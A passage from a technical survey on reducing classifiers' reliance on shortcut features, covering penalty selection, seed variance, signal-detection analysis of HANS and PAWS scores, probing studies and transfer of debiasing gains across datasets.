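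With BERT, MNLI accuracy was 51.5%, 72.1% and 79.7% on three random seeds. The ordinary model averaged 84.6%, so even the best seed was about five points lower. HANS accuracy stayed between 50.1% and 52.9%, compared with 52.4% for the ordinary model, so the drop in MNLI accuracy came with no gain in robustness. RoBERTa scored between 87.3% and 87.6% on MNLI with all three seeds.

Ravuru and Srivastava also counted how many coefficients for the shortcut features changed sign when they retrained BERT's head. Four changed on the worst seed, one on the middle seed and none on the best. They conclude that the L1 penalty was suppressing these features when it should have rebalanced them. This is plausible, but three seeds would fall into that order by chance one time in six, and the seed with no sign changes still lost accuracy.

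For their main experiments, they switched to an *L2 penalty*, which adds the squares of the weights and shrinks them without forcing them to zero. It was more stable, but it was also the version that lost 3.4 points on MNLI. Running only the third seed of the L1 version would have shown a moderate drop in performance and no sign of the collapse on the first seed. The selection rule therefore has to include results from several seeds before λ is fixed.

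### A protocol to fix before training

1. Set aside two validation sets from the training data, one drawn at random and one balanced for the shortcut. Aim for about 400 examples that break the shortcut, which gives a standard error of about 2.3 points at 70% accuracy. Leave the challenge sets and other distributions unopened.
2. List the values of λ, including zero, with each about three times the last. Fix the number of training steps and use at least three seeds per value, or five if the first three disagree. Give the unpenalised baseline as many tuning runs as the penalised model.
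3. Write down how much in-distribution accuracy you are willing to lose, and why. A limit of one point suits a task where the text settles the answer. Allow more where annotators often disagree.
4. Average the final checkpoints over seeds for each λ, and drop any λ that exceeds the limit. Of the rest, take the one with the highest accuracy on the balanced set, or the smallest λ if several are within a standard error of each other. If the balanced set is too small to separate them, take the largest λ within the limit.
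5. Check on edited pairs that reliance has fallen. If it hasn't, report that the penalty failed, and don't go looking for a λ that passes.
6. Run the chosen model and the baseline on the challenge sets and other distributions once. You can then test the remaining values of λ to see whether the effect grows with the penalty, but don't change your choice.
7. If you have no option but to select on challenge data, split it by template so that no sentence pattern appears in both halves. Report how many models you compared, and select the baseline in the same way.

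## Reading the challenge-set score and the cost on the original benchmark

Typically, a penalised model scores several points higher than the baseline on the challenge set and slightly lower on the original benchmark. The gain may mean that the model relies less on the shortcut, or just that it has become less likely to give the answer the shortcut suggests, regardless of what the sentences mean. The loss on the original benchmark can likewise come from dropping the shortcut or from damage to the rest of the model.

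### Telling a shifted answer habit from reduced reliance

Half the HANS pairs are entailments, so a model that switches some of its answers to "non-entailment" at random gains no accuracy on average. But a shift in threshold can raise the HANS average even if the model judges the sentences no better than before. Suppose BERT gives true entailments slightly higher scores than other pairs, but nearly every score is high enough for it to answer "entailment". Raising the score it needs for that answer will change more answers on the non-entailments than on the entailments, so the average will rise.

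Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study perception, separates the two effects:

d = z(a) + z(b)

Here a and b are the accuracies on the two answers, and z(p) is the value that a standard normal variable falls below with probability p. For example, z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. If the model's scores on each kind of example follow a bell curve, and both curves have the same spread, d is the distance between their centres in standard deviations. Moving the threshold changes a and b but not d. These assumptions hold only approximately, and d is unstable when an accuracy is close to 0% or 100%. Anyone with the model's raw scores can avoid the assumptions by calculating how often a random entailment scores higher than a random non-entailment.

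The table shows BERT's HANS results from Ravuru and Srivastava, averaged over three runs. The two halves of HANS are the same size, so the entailment column can be calculated from their other figures. The value of d is calculated from the averages for the two halves.

| Training | Non-entailments, word overlap | Non-entailments, subsequence | Non-entailments, constituent | Entailments | HANS overall | d |
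|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loss | 9.5% | 1.4% | 5.3% | 99.4% | 52.4% | 0.9 |
| Fine-tuning on balanced groups | 27.2% | 6.2% | 15.7% | 97.3% | 56.8% | 1.0 |
| SCER | 36.0% | 6.7% | 21.2% | 97.9% | 59.6% | 1.2 |
| Product of experts | 54.3% | 15.3% | 29.0% | 94.8% | 63.8% | 1.2 |
| Product of experts with group balancing | 55.5% | 19.3% | 34.7% | 93.5% | 65.0% | 1.2 |
| Extra weight on errors | 34.2% | 25.5% | 34.0% | 85.2% | 58.2% | 0.6 |
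| LEACE | 50.2% | 35.8% | 34.3% | 74.6% | 57.3% | 0.4 |

LEACE's results show why the overall score isn't enough. It raised the HANS average by five points and had the best score on subsequence non-entailments, but it got about a quarter of the entailments wrong. It predicts "entailment" less often than the baseline, and its d is less than half the baseline's, so it is also worse at distinguishing entailments from non-entailments. It also lost about 15 points on MNLI. Giving extra weight to the baseline's errors caused a milder form of the same problem. Ravuru and Srivastava write that accuracy on entailments stayed above 97% for every method except LEACE, but their overall scores imply only 85% for this weighting method and about 95% for product of experts. They give 72.2% for LEACE, a little below the figure in the table.

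Product of experts did better, but very unevenly. Its accuracy on word-overlap non-entailments, such as "The doctor was paid by the actor" with "The doctor paid the actor", rose 45 points to above 50%. It still gets about 85% of the subsequence ones wrong, such as "The doctor near the actor danced" with "The actor danced". Reporting only the word-overlap gain would be misleading.

The changes are uneven partly because the scores started at different levels. On the z scale, accuracy rose by 1.4 for word overlap, 1.2 for subsequences and 1.1 for constituents, but fell by 0.9 for entailments. A general move away from the answer "entailment" could therefore account for about 60% to 80% of each gain, and better judgement of the sentences for the rest. This estimate is rough because the baseline's entailment accuracy is so close to 100%.

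RoBERTa with ordinary training scored 80.5% on the word-overlap non-entailments but only 30.2% on the subsequence ones. Product of experts raised these scores to 88.4% and 36.4%. The stronger pretrained model therefore got most of the word-overlap cases right without any penalty, and the penalty helped little with the subsequence cases.

The same question arises outside NLI. Ravuru and Srivastava used product of experts to train models on CivilComments, either with the patterns UNMASK had found or with a list of single words picked by a simpler statistic. For all eight identities, BERT was more accurate on non-toxic comments and less accurate on toxic ones with the UNMASK patterns than with the word list. They interpret this as a sign that the penalty suppressed the link between identity and toxicity more heavily. The results could also occur if the model was less likely to label any comment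 toxic, whether or not it mentioned an identity. Comparing the two models on comments that mention no identity would help distinguish these explanations.

### Question pairs and PAWS

An overall score is even harder to interpret when the challenge set is unbalanced. In the Quora part of PAWS, Zhang and colleagues labelled 31.3% of the pairs as paraphrases, so a model that always answers "not a paraphrase" scores 68.7%. None of the methods in *DBR*'s comparison reaches that score.

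| Training on Quora | Quora | PAWS | Change on Quora | Change on PAWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loss | 91.0% | 33.5% | | |
| Example reweighting | 85.2% | 57.4% | −5.8 | +23.9 |
| Learned-mixin | 86.6% | 56.8% | −4.4 | +23.3 |
| Confidence regularisation | 89.0% | 43.0% | −2.0 | +9.5 |
| DBR | 90.7% | 41.8% | −0.3 | +8.3 |

Read at face value, reweighting buys a large gain at a high price and DBR buys a smaller one almost for free. But most PAWS pairs are not paraphrases, so a model can gain a lot just by giving that answer more often. *DBR* does not report the two answers separately. Utama and colleagues do, for similar methods:

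| Training on Quora | Quora, paraphrases | Quora, others | PAWS, paraphrases | PAWS, others | d on PAWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loss | 88.4% | 92.5% | 96.9% | 9.8% | 0.57 |
| Learned-mixin | 77.5% | 91.9% | 69.7% | 51.7% | 0.56 |
| Product of experts | 80.8% | 93.5% | 71.0% | 49.9% | 0.55 |
| Confidence regularisation | 85.0% | 91.5% | 91.0% | 19.8% | 0.49 |

No method has a higher d than the baseline. The formula predicts that if the baseline's threshold were moved so that it got 71.0% of paraphrases right, it would get 50.8% of non-paraphrases right. Product of experts got 49.9%. Its 40-point gain on non-paraphrases is therefore about what we would expect if it had learned nothing new about word order. The Quora results also fit this explanation, since product of experts lost 7.6 points on paraphrases and gained one point on non-paraphrases.

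The same calculation applies to reweighting. If the threshold of Utama and colleagues' baseline were moved until it got about 70% of the paraphrases and 52% of the other pairs right, it would score about 57.5% on PAWS overall, almost exactly the score for reweighting. A much smaller move would be enough to reach DBR's 41.8%. This doesn't prove that either gain comes from a change in how readily the model labels pairs as paraphrases, but neither overall score is evidence against it. The comparison is also weak because *DBR* took the reweighting figures from an earlier paper, whose training set-up may have differed.

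When Zhang and colleagues added about 12,000 PAWS pairs to the Quora training data, BERT scored 85% on PAWS with no loss on Quora. This gain is more convincing because a model cannot reach that score by always giving the same answer.

### Editing the feature out

Another way to measure reliance is with the edited pairs from UNMASK, in which GPT-4o removed a surface pattern but kept the correct answer. Ravuru and Srivastava compared how far these edits moved BERT's probabilities before and after debiasing.

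| Method | Reduction in the average shift | Standard deviation over three runs |
|---|---|---|
| Final layer retrained on balanced groups | 62.3% | 6.3 |
| Same, with randomly chosen training examples mixed in | 60.2% | 4.7 |
| Whole model fine-tuned on balanced groups | 61.9% | 5.9 |
| Product of experts | 51.7% | 22.8 |

All four methods reduced the shift by more than half on average, so about 40% to 50% of the measured reliance remained. Results for product of experts varied so much that a run one standard deviation below its average reduction would leave about 70%. Ravuru and Srivastava did not run this test on SCER or LEACE.

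The ranking differs from the one on HANS, where product of experts beat fine-tuning on balanced groups by seven points. The two rankings are compatible because the edits remove nine patterns, including negation and length, from ordinary MNLI pairs, while HANS tests only word overlap, often with sentence structures that are rare in MNLI.

A change in how often the model predicts a label can also distort this test, because the same change in log-odds moves a probability more near 50% than near 0% or 100%. Suppose an edit lowers the log-odds of "entailment" by 1. If the model starts at 50%, its probability falls to 27%, a shift of 23 points. If a penalty has made the model less likely to predict "entailment" in general, so that it starts at 10%, the same edit lowers the probability to 4%, a shift of six points. The measured reliance has dropped by nearly three-quarters, although the edit's effect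 on the log-odds is the same. Reporting the change in log-odds avoids this problem.

### How many training runs a claim needs

McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned the same pretrained BERT on MNLI 100 times. The runs differed only in the starting weights of the final classifier and the order of the training examples. On MNLI, every run scored between 83.6% and 84.8%, and two runs gave the same answer on an average of 93.1% of the examples. On the word-overlap non-entailments in HANS, accuracy ranged from 5% to 55%, with a mean of 28% and a standard deviation of 12 points.

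Accuracy varied less between runs on the other HANS categories, from 1% to 14% on the subsequence non-entailments and from 3% to 24% on the constituent ones. Within the word-overlap category, accuracy on sentences with subject and object swapped ranged from 0% to 66%, but no run got more than 4% of the passives right. A model can therefore have a good average for the category and still get nearly every example of one construction wrong.

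Sampling error in the test set can't explain this spread, because the category has 5,000 pairs, which would give a standard deviation of only about 0.6 points at 28% accuracy. The runs learned different things, and they may fall into distinct groups. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes a later analysis of the same 100 models, which found that the models that did well on this category and those that failed lie in separate basins of the training loss. If so, the average of three runs depends heavily on how many happen to land in each basin.

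For two methods whose scores both have a standard deviation of σ, the number of runs needed to detect a true difference of Δ is roughly

n = 16σ² / Δ²

for each method. This gives an 80% chance of a significant result at the 5% level. With σ = 12, and a small correction for low numbers of runs, the requirements are:

| True difference on word-overlap non-entailments | Runs of each method |
|---|---|
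| 5 points | 92 |
| 10 points | 24 |
| 20 points | 7 |
| 30 points | 4 |

Three to five runs, which are enough to choose λ on balanced validation data, are therefore too few to rank two debiasing methods on this category unless the difference is very large. They are enough to show that some penalties have an effect. In Ravuru and Srivastava's three runs, product of experts raised accuracy by 44.8 points, with standard deviations of 18.9 for the penalised model and 9.8 for the baseline. The 95% confidence interval for the gain is about 6 to 84 points, so the gain is probably real, but its size is very uncertain. The gain on subsequences was much smaller, at 13.9 points, but the evidence for it is firmer because its interval is about 8 to 20 points.

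Losses on the original benchmark take fewer runs to detect. MNLI scores have a standard deviation of about 0.3 points, so three runs of each model are usually enough to detect a one-point loss. Detecting a 0.3-point loss would take about 17 runs of each. DBR lost 0.3 points on Quora, with no measure of spread reported, so "no detectable loss" describes the result more fairly than "a loss of 0.3".

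Keeping only the runs that do best on validation data doesn't solve the problem. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) reports results from fine-tuning BERT-base 1,000 times on MRPC, a small paraphrase dataset. The 15% of runs with the best validation scores were only 0.09 points better than average on the test set. The standard deviation of error between runs was 0.80 points on the test set, but only an estimated 0.21 points on the distribution it was drawn from, so most of the apparent difference between runs was luck with that particular test set. For BERT-large, the same two figures were 2.24 and 2.08 points, so its runs did differ in quality. On MNLI, scores on the ordinary validation set couldn't identify the runs that generalise to HANS, because all 100 runs scored nearly the same.

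### The shortcut is still in the representation

A model that relies less on a feature may still contain as much information about it, or more. Mendelson and Belinkov (2021), in *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible*, tested this on models fine-tuned on MNLI, SNLI and FEVER. They removed each model's final classifier and trained a linear probe on the classifier's input vector to predict whether the hypothesis used only words from the premise, whether it copied an unbroken stretch of the premise, or whether it contained one of 27 negation words. Half the examples in each probing set had the property being probed. They trained every model with five random seeds.

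Besides accuracy, they measured how easily the probe could extract the property, based on how many bits it takes to send the labels to someone who already has the vectors. The sender trains a probe on the labels sent so far and uses its predictions to encode the next batch, so better predictions make the message shorter. *Compression* is the length of the message without a probe divided by its length with one. Each label takes one bit without a probe, so a compression of 3.2 means an average of about 0.31 bits per label, and 4.8 means about 0.21.

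These are some MNLI results. Focal reweighting multiplies each example's loss by (1 − b_y)^γ, where b_y is the bias-only model's probability for the correct label, so γ = 1 gives ordinary example reweighting.

| Model | Compression, word overlap | HANS non-entailments, word overlap | Compression, subsequence | HANS non-entailments, subsequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained BERT, no fine-tuning | 1.9 | – | 1.9 | – |
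| Ordinary loss | 3.2 | 38.9% | 3.2 | 6.5% |
| Product of experts with TinyBERT | 3.6 | 63.5% | 3.9 | 13.2% |
| Confidence regularisation | 4.6 | 53.2% | 4.3 | 18.4% |
| Focal reweighting with TinyBERT | 4.8 | 75.3% | 4.6 | 45.9% |

Mendelson and Belinkov found that fine-tuning made the shortcut easier to extract, and that every debiasing method they tried on MNLI made it easier still. Strengthening the penalty in focal reweighting by raising γ from 1 to 4 also raised compression. Most MNLI pairs whose hypothesis copies the premise's words are entailments, so a probe might partly be detecting the model's answer instead of the overlap, but the same trends held within each label.

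On SNLI, some methods were exceptions and made the model more robust without making the shortcut easier to extract. Confidence regularisation lowered compression for word overlap from 4.6 to 4.2, while accuracy on the matching HANS non-entailments rose from 48.4% to 62.0%. One version of focal reweighting showed the same pattern.

Mendelson and Belinkov also make a stronger claim, that the more robust a model becomes, the more of the bias it encodes. Their evidence for this, a trend among the debiased models, is less convincing than the comparison with the baseline on MNLI word overlap. Across seven combinations of dataset and shortcut, the correlation between robustness and compression ranged from −0.26 to 0.76, and only negation on MNLI gave a negative value. Each correlation covers only six to eight models, so it would have to exceed roughly 0.71 to 0.81, depending on the number of models,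 to be significant at the 5% level, and none of the seven does.

The increase may occur because the losses in these experiments put more weight on non-entailments with full word overlap. To classify these correctly, a model has to detect the overlap and then check whether the grammar changes the meaning, so training may make the overlap easier to extract while teaching the model to use it differently. This would fit Joshi and colleagues' argument that NLI models need word overlap in combination with other features. Mendelson and Belinkov caution that easier extraction isn't necessarily bad. They also probed the models for nine general linguistic properties, such as tense and sentence length, and found little difference between debiased and ordinary fine-tuning, so the increase is fairly specific to the shortcuts.

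A probe tests whether a classifier could read the feature from the representation, while the edit test measures whether this model's own classifier uses it. A better challenge-set score, or even a good edit test, supports the claim that the model relies less on the feature, but not that the penalty removed it from the representation. If the feature is still there and someone later fine-tunes the model on data with the same shortcut, the new classifier can pick it up straight away. LEACE does prevent linear classifiers from reading the feature, but its results on HANS and MNLI show how much else it can remove.

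The baseline scored 38.9% on word-overlap non-entailments, while the 100 runs by McCoy and colleagues averaged 28% and Ravuru and Srivastava's baseline scored 9.5%. All of these models are BERT-base trained on MNLI with the ordinary loss. Comparing a penalised model with a baseline from another paper can therefore overstate or understate the gain by nearly 30 points.

### Where the loss on the original benchmark comes from

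When a shortcut really does predict the label, even a perfect penalty can lower the score on the original benchmark. In the worked example at the start, it lowers the score by ten points. This kind of loss should occur mainly on examples where the text doesn't settle the answer and the shortcut happened to point to the right label.

Models trained with reweighting or product of experts learn little from examples that the bias-only model solves. Reweighting removes at least 80% of an example's weight when the bias-only model gives the correct label a probability above 0.8. Utama and colleagues' bias-only model exceeded that probability on 53% of the Quora training examples and 12% of those in MNLI. Reweighting therefore removes at least 42% of the total weight in Quora but may remove as little as 10% in MNLI, which may be one reason why debiasing tends to lower the original benchmark score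 more on Quora. This problem is avoidable in principle. More training data would reduce it, and so would adding back some of the ordinary training loss, as Sanh and colleagues did.

**Suppression of legitimate features.** A penalty can also weaken features that the model should use, particularly when they occur together with the shortcut. Hong, Papanikolaou and Parbhoo (2025), in *Do Regularization Methods for Shortcut Mitigation Work As Intended?*, analyse this for a linear layer on top of features that another model has extracted. The penalty does not apply to the weights of features known to cause the outcome. The remaining features are a mixture of unknown causes and shortcuts that nobody can tell apart, so the penalty applies to all of them.

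The effect of an L2 penalty is easiest to see if one rewrites the penalised features as a set of uncorrelated combinations. The penalty then multiplies the weight on each combination by

s / (s + λ)

where s is the variance of the combination after removing whatever the known causes explain. Nothing in this factor depends on whether a combination reflects a cause or a shortcut. The penalty shrinks both, and it shrinks low-variance combinations the most.

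Suppose a cause and a shortcut each have a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.8, and the outcome depends only on the cause, with a weight of 1. With plenty of data, an unpenalised model learns weights of 1 for the cause and 0 for the shortcut. Scaled to unit length, the sum of the two features has a variance of 1.8 and their difference has a variance of 0.2, so an L2 penalty with λ = 0.5 multiplies the weights on these combinations by 0.78 and 0.29. The penalised model therefore has weights of 0.53 for the cause and 0.25 for the shortcut. The penalty has roughly halved the legitimate weight and introduced reliance on the shortcut. Hong and colleagues state that an L2 penalty never increases the size of a shortcut's weight, but their proof covers only the combinations, and this example shows that the claim can fail for individual features.

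An L1 penalty tends to keep one of several correlated features and set the others to zero. In the example it does well, giving weights of 0.75 and 0 at the same λ. But if the cause and the shortcut are perfectly correlated, the penalty is the same whichever one the model keeps, so L1 may keep only the shortcut. If the shortcut also has twice the scale, it needs only half the weight, so its penalty is smaller and L1 will select it. Hong and colleagues recommend standardising the features first, which removes the advantage of scale, but the penalties are then equal and L1 may still keep the shortcut.

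They also consider giving each feature its own penalty, with stronger penalties for features whose estimated causal effect on the outcome is smaller. This can protect the real causes, but only if the estimates are good. A mistaken estimate can make the model favour the shortcut. Fine-tuning changes the encoder along with the final layer, so none of these results carries over directly to models like the BERT classifiers above. The results apply most closely to methods that freeze the encoder and retrain only the last layer.

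Removing legitimate features outright can greatly lower a model's score, as an experiment by Ravuru and Srivastava shows. They applied several debiasing methods to BERT on the IMDB film reviews, treating sentiment words such as "stupid" and "excellent" as the shortcuts. The ordinary model scored 92.1%. Product of experts and retraining the final layer gave scores within 0.3 points of that, but LEACE reduced the score to 72.2%. Although this was a single run, a 20-point loss is far larger than the usual variation between runs on this kind of task.

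### Telling the causes apart

Utama and colleagues found that adding the bias-only model back restored their model's MNLI accuracy. This confirms that the loss was on examples the shortcut can solve, but it doesn't show whether the model lost only the cue or also failed to learn the task from those examples. Annotator disagreement can help distinguish the two. If accuracy falls mainly on pairs where the five MNLI annotators disagreed, the model has probably lost a cue that helped it guess. If it also falls on pairs where all five agreed, the penalty has probably damaged its ability to do the task.

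The 100 BERT runs provide a second check on a penalised model. Of the 9,815 pairs in MNLI's matched development set, all 100 runs got 6,526 right and 526 wrong. Ordinary variation between runs therefore rarely causes an error on the 6,526. If a penalised model gets many of them wrong, it has changed systematically. Some of these pairs may be easy only because of the shortcut, so the new errors are worth reading. Errors on contradictions that depend on the word "not", for example, would suggest that a penalty on negation is too strong. Lowering λ or estimating how much the word should matter would then be better than accepting lower accuracy for the sake of robustness.

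## Testing whether the gain carries over to other distributions

A model that improves on HANS has become better at sentences that researchers wrote to defeat one shortcut. People who develop penalties usually hope for more. *When and Why Does Bias Mitigation Work?* (Ravichander, Stacey and Rei, 2023) describes the goal as getting models to learn useful, task-relevant features instead of spurious ones. A penalty that achieves this should also raise accuracy on datasets that have little to do with the shortcut, whereas one that only reduces reliance on the shortcut should raise accuracy only on data where the shortcut often gives the wrong answer.

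### Where a gain should carry over

Matton and colleagues, who remove shortcuts at test time by averaging over edited inputs, make the narrower prediction precise. They consider test sets that differ from the training data only in how often each value of the shortcut occurs with each label. Suppose that the shortcut s and the task evidence are independent given the label. The log-odds that a perfectly fitted model gives to label 1 are then the log-odds from the task evidence alone plus a constant for the shortcut:

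c(s) = log [P(s | label 1) / P(s | label 0)]

In the main experiments, one shortcut value appeared in 95% of the training examples with label 0 and 5% of those with label 1, so c(s) was −2.94 for that value. If the task evidence alone gives label 1 a probability of 80%, this shortcut value lowers that to 17%. A penalty that removes c(s) changes the log-odds by the same amount wherever the value appears, which improves predictions when the shortcut points to the wrong label but worsens them when it points to the right one.

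Matton and colleagues fine-tuned six open-weight models, with 1.5 to 12 billion parameters, on two tasks and then reversed the correlation between the shortcut and the label in the test data. In one task, the model judged whether the solution to a maths problem was correct, and the shortcut was a sentence giving the user's opinion of the solution. In the other, it decided whether a biography described an attorney or a paralegal, and the shortcut was the person's gender. They measured AUROC, the chance that a random example with label 1 scores higher than a random example with label 0, so guessing gives 0.5.

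The fine-tuned models averaged 0.06 to 0.08 on the maths task and 0.27 to 0.38 on the biographies, depending on which tokens the training loss covered. Models trained on data in which the shortcut didn't predict the label averaged 0.69 to 0.79 on maths and 0.94 to 0.95 on the biographies, so a method could gain a lot when only the correlation changes. Even before fine-tuning, the models scored just 0.11 on the reversed maths data, because they already tended to agree with the user. A method such as GRASP, which only stops fine-tuning from strengthening a shortcut, would not reduce that tendency.

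Real datasets differ from each other in many ways at once, but a rough calculation is still useful. Let w be the share of test examples on which the shortcut points to a wrong answer and r the share on which it points to the right one. If the penalty raises accuracy by f on the former and lowers it by l on the latter, the overall change is

w · f − r · l

On HANS, w and r are both one half. Product of experts with group balancing, the best method for BERT in the comparison by Ravuru and Srivastava, raised accuracy by about 31 points on the non-entailments and lowered it by about 6 on the entailments, for an overall gain of 12.6 points. With the same f and l, the penalty would help on a dataset's full-overlap pairs only if at least 16% of them were non-entailments. In MNLI 11% are, so the penalty would lower accuracy on those pairs by about two points. They make up less than 1% of MNLI, so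 the total score would change by around a hundredth of a point.

The values of f and l come from the unusual sentences in HANS and may differ in other datasets. The penalty also covered more common patterns, such as negation, which could affect many more examples. But overlap alone gives no reason to expect a 12-point gain on HANS to show up in an ordinary NLI dataset.

### From MNLI to SNLI and ANLI

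Ravuru and Srivastava evaluated their MNLI-trained models on HANS and other NLI datasets, with three seeds per method. The table gives the changes from ordinary training in percentage points.

| Training on MNLI | BERT, HANS | BERT, SNLI | RoBERTa, HANS | RoBERTa, SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loss (accuracy) | 52.4% | 80.1% | 74.5% | 84.3% |
| Fine-tuning on balanced groups | +4.4 | −0.5 | +2.3 | 0.0 |
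| SCER | +7.2 | +0.3 | +0.8 | +0.5 |
| Product of experts | +11.4 | +0.2 | +3.5 | +0.4 |
| Product of experts with group balancing | +12.6 | −0.1 | +4.1 | +0.2 |
| Extra weight on errors | +5.8 | −4.7 | −2.0 | −2.4 |
| LEACE | +4.9 | −17.5 | −2.9 | −2.0 |

The best method on HANS left SNLI accuracy unchanged for both models, and for BERT it also stayed within 1.2 points of the baseline on MNLI. SNLI scores varied by about half a point between BERT runs, so three runs of each method would probably have been enough to detect a gain of 1.5 points, but not one of half a point. The calculation above predicts these flat scores. They are evidence against the idea that the penalty made BERT better at inference in general, but they don't suggest that the penalty failed.

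Losses carried over to other test sets much more readily than gains. LEACE lowered BERT's score even more on SNLI than on MNLI, and giving extra weight to the baseline's errors lowered its SNLI score by almost five points.

ANLI scores can't show whether any gain transferred, because they were all below chance, and a model that starts below chance can gain a few points by making its answers more random. BERT trained with product of experts scored 22.9%, 28.4% and 29.9% on the three rounds, and SCER's scores were within half a point of those. RoBERTa with product of experts scored 31.8%, 27.4% and 29.8%.

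Ravuru and Srivastava's IMDB experiment is close to a negative control, because their editing test had revealed no reliance on the sentiment words that the debiasing methods targeted. If penalties help by reducing such reliance, they should bring no gain on other sentiment datasets.

| Training on IMDB (one run each) | SST-2 | Yelp | TweetEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loss | 87.8% | 91.4% | 79.0% |
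| Final layer retrained on balanced groups | 89.0% | 90.7% | 75.3% |
| SCER | 87.6% | 91.8% | 80.1% |
| LEACE | 84.2% | 79.9% | 62.8% |

Retraining the final layer gained about a point on SST-2 but lost almost four on TweetEval, a set of Twitter posts. SCER's changes were all small, with some scores rising and others falling. With only one run per method, none of the gains can be distinguished from luck. A researcher who had tested retraining only on SST-2 could still have reported that the gain transferred.

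### Sentiment and topics without further training

An NLI model can classify texts for a task it never trained on. The text serves as the premise, each possible label becomes a hypothesis, and the model predicts the label whose hypothesis gets the highest probability of entailment. Ravuru and Srivastava used this *zero-shot* set-up to test their MNLI models on SST-2 and on AG News, where the task is to identify the topic of a news article.

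| Training on MNLI | BERT, sentiment | BERT, topic | RoBERTa, sentiment | RoBERTa, topic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loss (accuracy) | 81.2% | 66.8% | 81.2% | 57.6% |
| Final layer retrained on balanced groups | −0.2 | −0.6 | −1.1 | −1.6 |
| Fine-tuning on balanced groups | −0.7 | −6.9 | −0.7 | +0.7 |
| SCER | −0.4 | −2.9 | −2.0 | −2.0 |
| Product of experts | +0.8 | −5.8 | −1.5 | −1.8 |
| Product of experts with group balancing | +0.2 | −5.8 | −0.7 | −1.9 |
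| Extra weight on errors | +2.0 | −12.6 | +3.0 | +9.0 |
| LEACE | −0.8 | −1.2 | −3.6 | +4.1 |

Of the 28 changes, 21 are negative, but this is weaker evidence than it seems. Every method in a column is compared with the same baseline, so one lucky set of baseline runs would make all of them look worse. BERT's topic scores are also very noisy. Their standard deviation was 5.2 points with ordinary training and 7.8 with product of experts, so a six-point drop over three runs could easily be chance.

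The nine-point gain for RoBERTa, however, is large relative to the standard deviations, which were only 2.3 and 1.2 points. It came from giving extra weight to errors, a method that had lowered RoBERTa's scores on both HANS and SNLI. LEACE, the other method that made RoBERTa worse on HANS, had the second-largest gain on topics. Product of experts with group balancing was best on HANS but lost about two points on topics. For this model, choosing a method by its HANS score would have been a poor way to improve topic classification. The pattern may not hold for other models, as the same weighting method had the worst topic score of all with BERT, where its standard deviation was almost 16 points.

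Ravuru and Srivastava suggest that removing NLI shortcuts disrupts surface patterns that are useful for other tasks. Word overlap is a plausible example. If an article contains the word "sports" and the hypothesis says the article is about sports, the shared word is good evidence that the hypothesis is true. A model that has learned to discount shared words because they were misleading in MNLI would lose some of that evidence. In the formula, r is large and w is small, so a successful penalty lowers the score.

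### A different shortcut changes the ranking

A method can also transfer in the sense that it still works when someone retrains a model for a new task with a new shortcut. Anyone who chooses a method from published results relies on this. Ravuru and Srivastava ran nearly the same set of methods on CivilComments, where the shortcut is the mention of an identity, and the methods' ranking changed almost completely.

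| Training on CivilComments | BERT, worst group | RoBERTa, worst group |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loss | 59.0% | 55.7% |
| Final layer retrained on balanced groups | 71.8% | 72.1% |
| Fine-tuning on balanced groups | 67.0% | 71.8% |
| SCER | 67.1% | 67.6% |
| Product of experts | 66.0% | 64.9% |
| LEACE | 65.4% | 64.6% |
| Product of experts with group balancing | 64.7% | 61.8% |

The method that did best on HANS does worst of the debiasing methods here, with both models. Retraining only the final layer does best, although it had made BERT worse on MNLI. Its result is close to the 70.1% that an earlier paper reported for the same method with hand-labelled groups.

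Ravuru and Srivastava's explanation is that BERT's encoder already separates toxic from non-toxic comments well, so adjusting the final layer is enough. In MNLI the shortcuts involve relations between two sentences and affect all three labels, and a new final layer on a frozen encoder can't do much to correct them. This explanation fits the results, but two tasks aren't enough to test it. The advantage of one pretrained model over another doesn't carry over reliably either. RoBERTa's baseline was 22 points better than BERT's on HANS but 3.3 points worse on the worst group in CivilComments.

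All six methods improved on ordinary training, which is a kind of transfer, but worst-group accuracy can rise without the model getting better overall. For BERT, average accuracy across the 16 groups was 77.7% with the ordinary loss and 77.6% with product of experts, while the standard deviation between groups fell from 14.2 points to 9.3. The penalty raised accuracy on groups where the model had done badly and lowered it on groups where it had done well. That may be exactly what a moderation team wants, but the model did not get better at recognising toxicity on average.

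### Studies that found broader gains

Some earlier results are more encouraging. Belinkov and colleagues trained models adversarially and saw the largest gain on a dataset whose give-away words differ greatly from those in SNLI. This fits the prediction, although they tuned the settings separately for each test set. Penalties based on human explanations also helped on some outside datasets, but apparently not because the models relied more on the right words.

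The widest improvement across different shortcuts comes from Wu, Gardner and colleagues (2022), in *Generating Data to Mitigate Spurious Correlations in Natural Language Inference Datasets*. Their main method changes the training data, and the penalty in it applies to the model that writes the data:

1. Fine-tune GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, to write NLI examples like those in MNLI or SNLI.
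2. List the features that should not predict the label, which are single words and word pairs, the length of the hypothesis, word overlap, and the guess of a hypothesis-only model. Use Gardner and colleagues' z statistic to find the ones most strongly linked to each label.
3. Divide the original examples into those that contain one of these features with its associated label and those that don't. Train the generator further to produce the clean examples, and penalise it for producing the tokens responsible for the correlation in the others.
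4. Generate new examples, discard any whose label a RoBERTa-large classifier doubts, and filter the rest by the same statistic.

The third step includes the penalty for efficiency, because without it the filter removed about 85% of the examples generated from SNLI. A standard BERT then trains on the final dataset with the standard loss.

Wu and colleagues also combined the data with product of experts, using the version from Karimi Mahabadi, Belinkov and Henderson's *End-to-End Bias Mitigation by Modelling Biases in Corpora* (2020). The table shows BERT's accuracy on the matched-genre part of MNLI, on MNLI-hard, on HANS and on a suite of seven adversarial tests. The product-of-experts rows come from single runs, and the other rows are averages of five runs.

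| Training | MNLI | MNLI-hard | HANS | Adversarial suite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI, ordinary loss | 83.9% | 76.4% | 54.4% | 71.2% |
| MNLI plus filtered new examples | 84.7% | 79.0% | 62.6% | 74.3% |
| Filtered MNLI plus filtered new examples | 82.6% | 78.9% | 67.7% | 75.4% |
| MNLI, product of experts | 84.4% | 78.4% | 63.4% | – |
| MNLI plus filtered new examples, product of experts | 85.2% | 80.5% | 68.8% | – |

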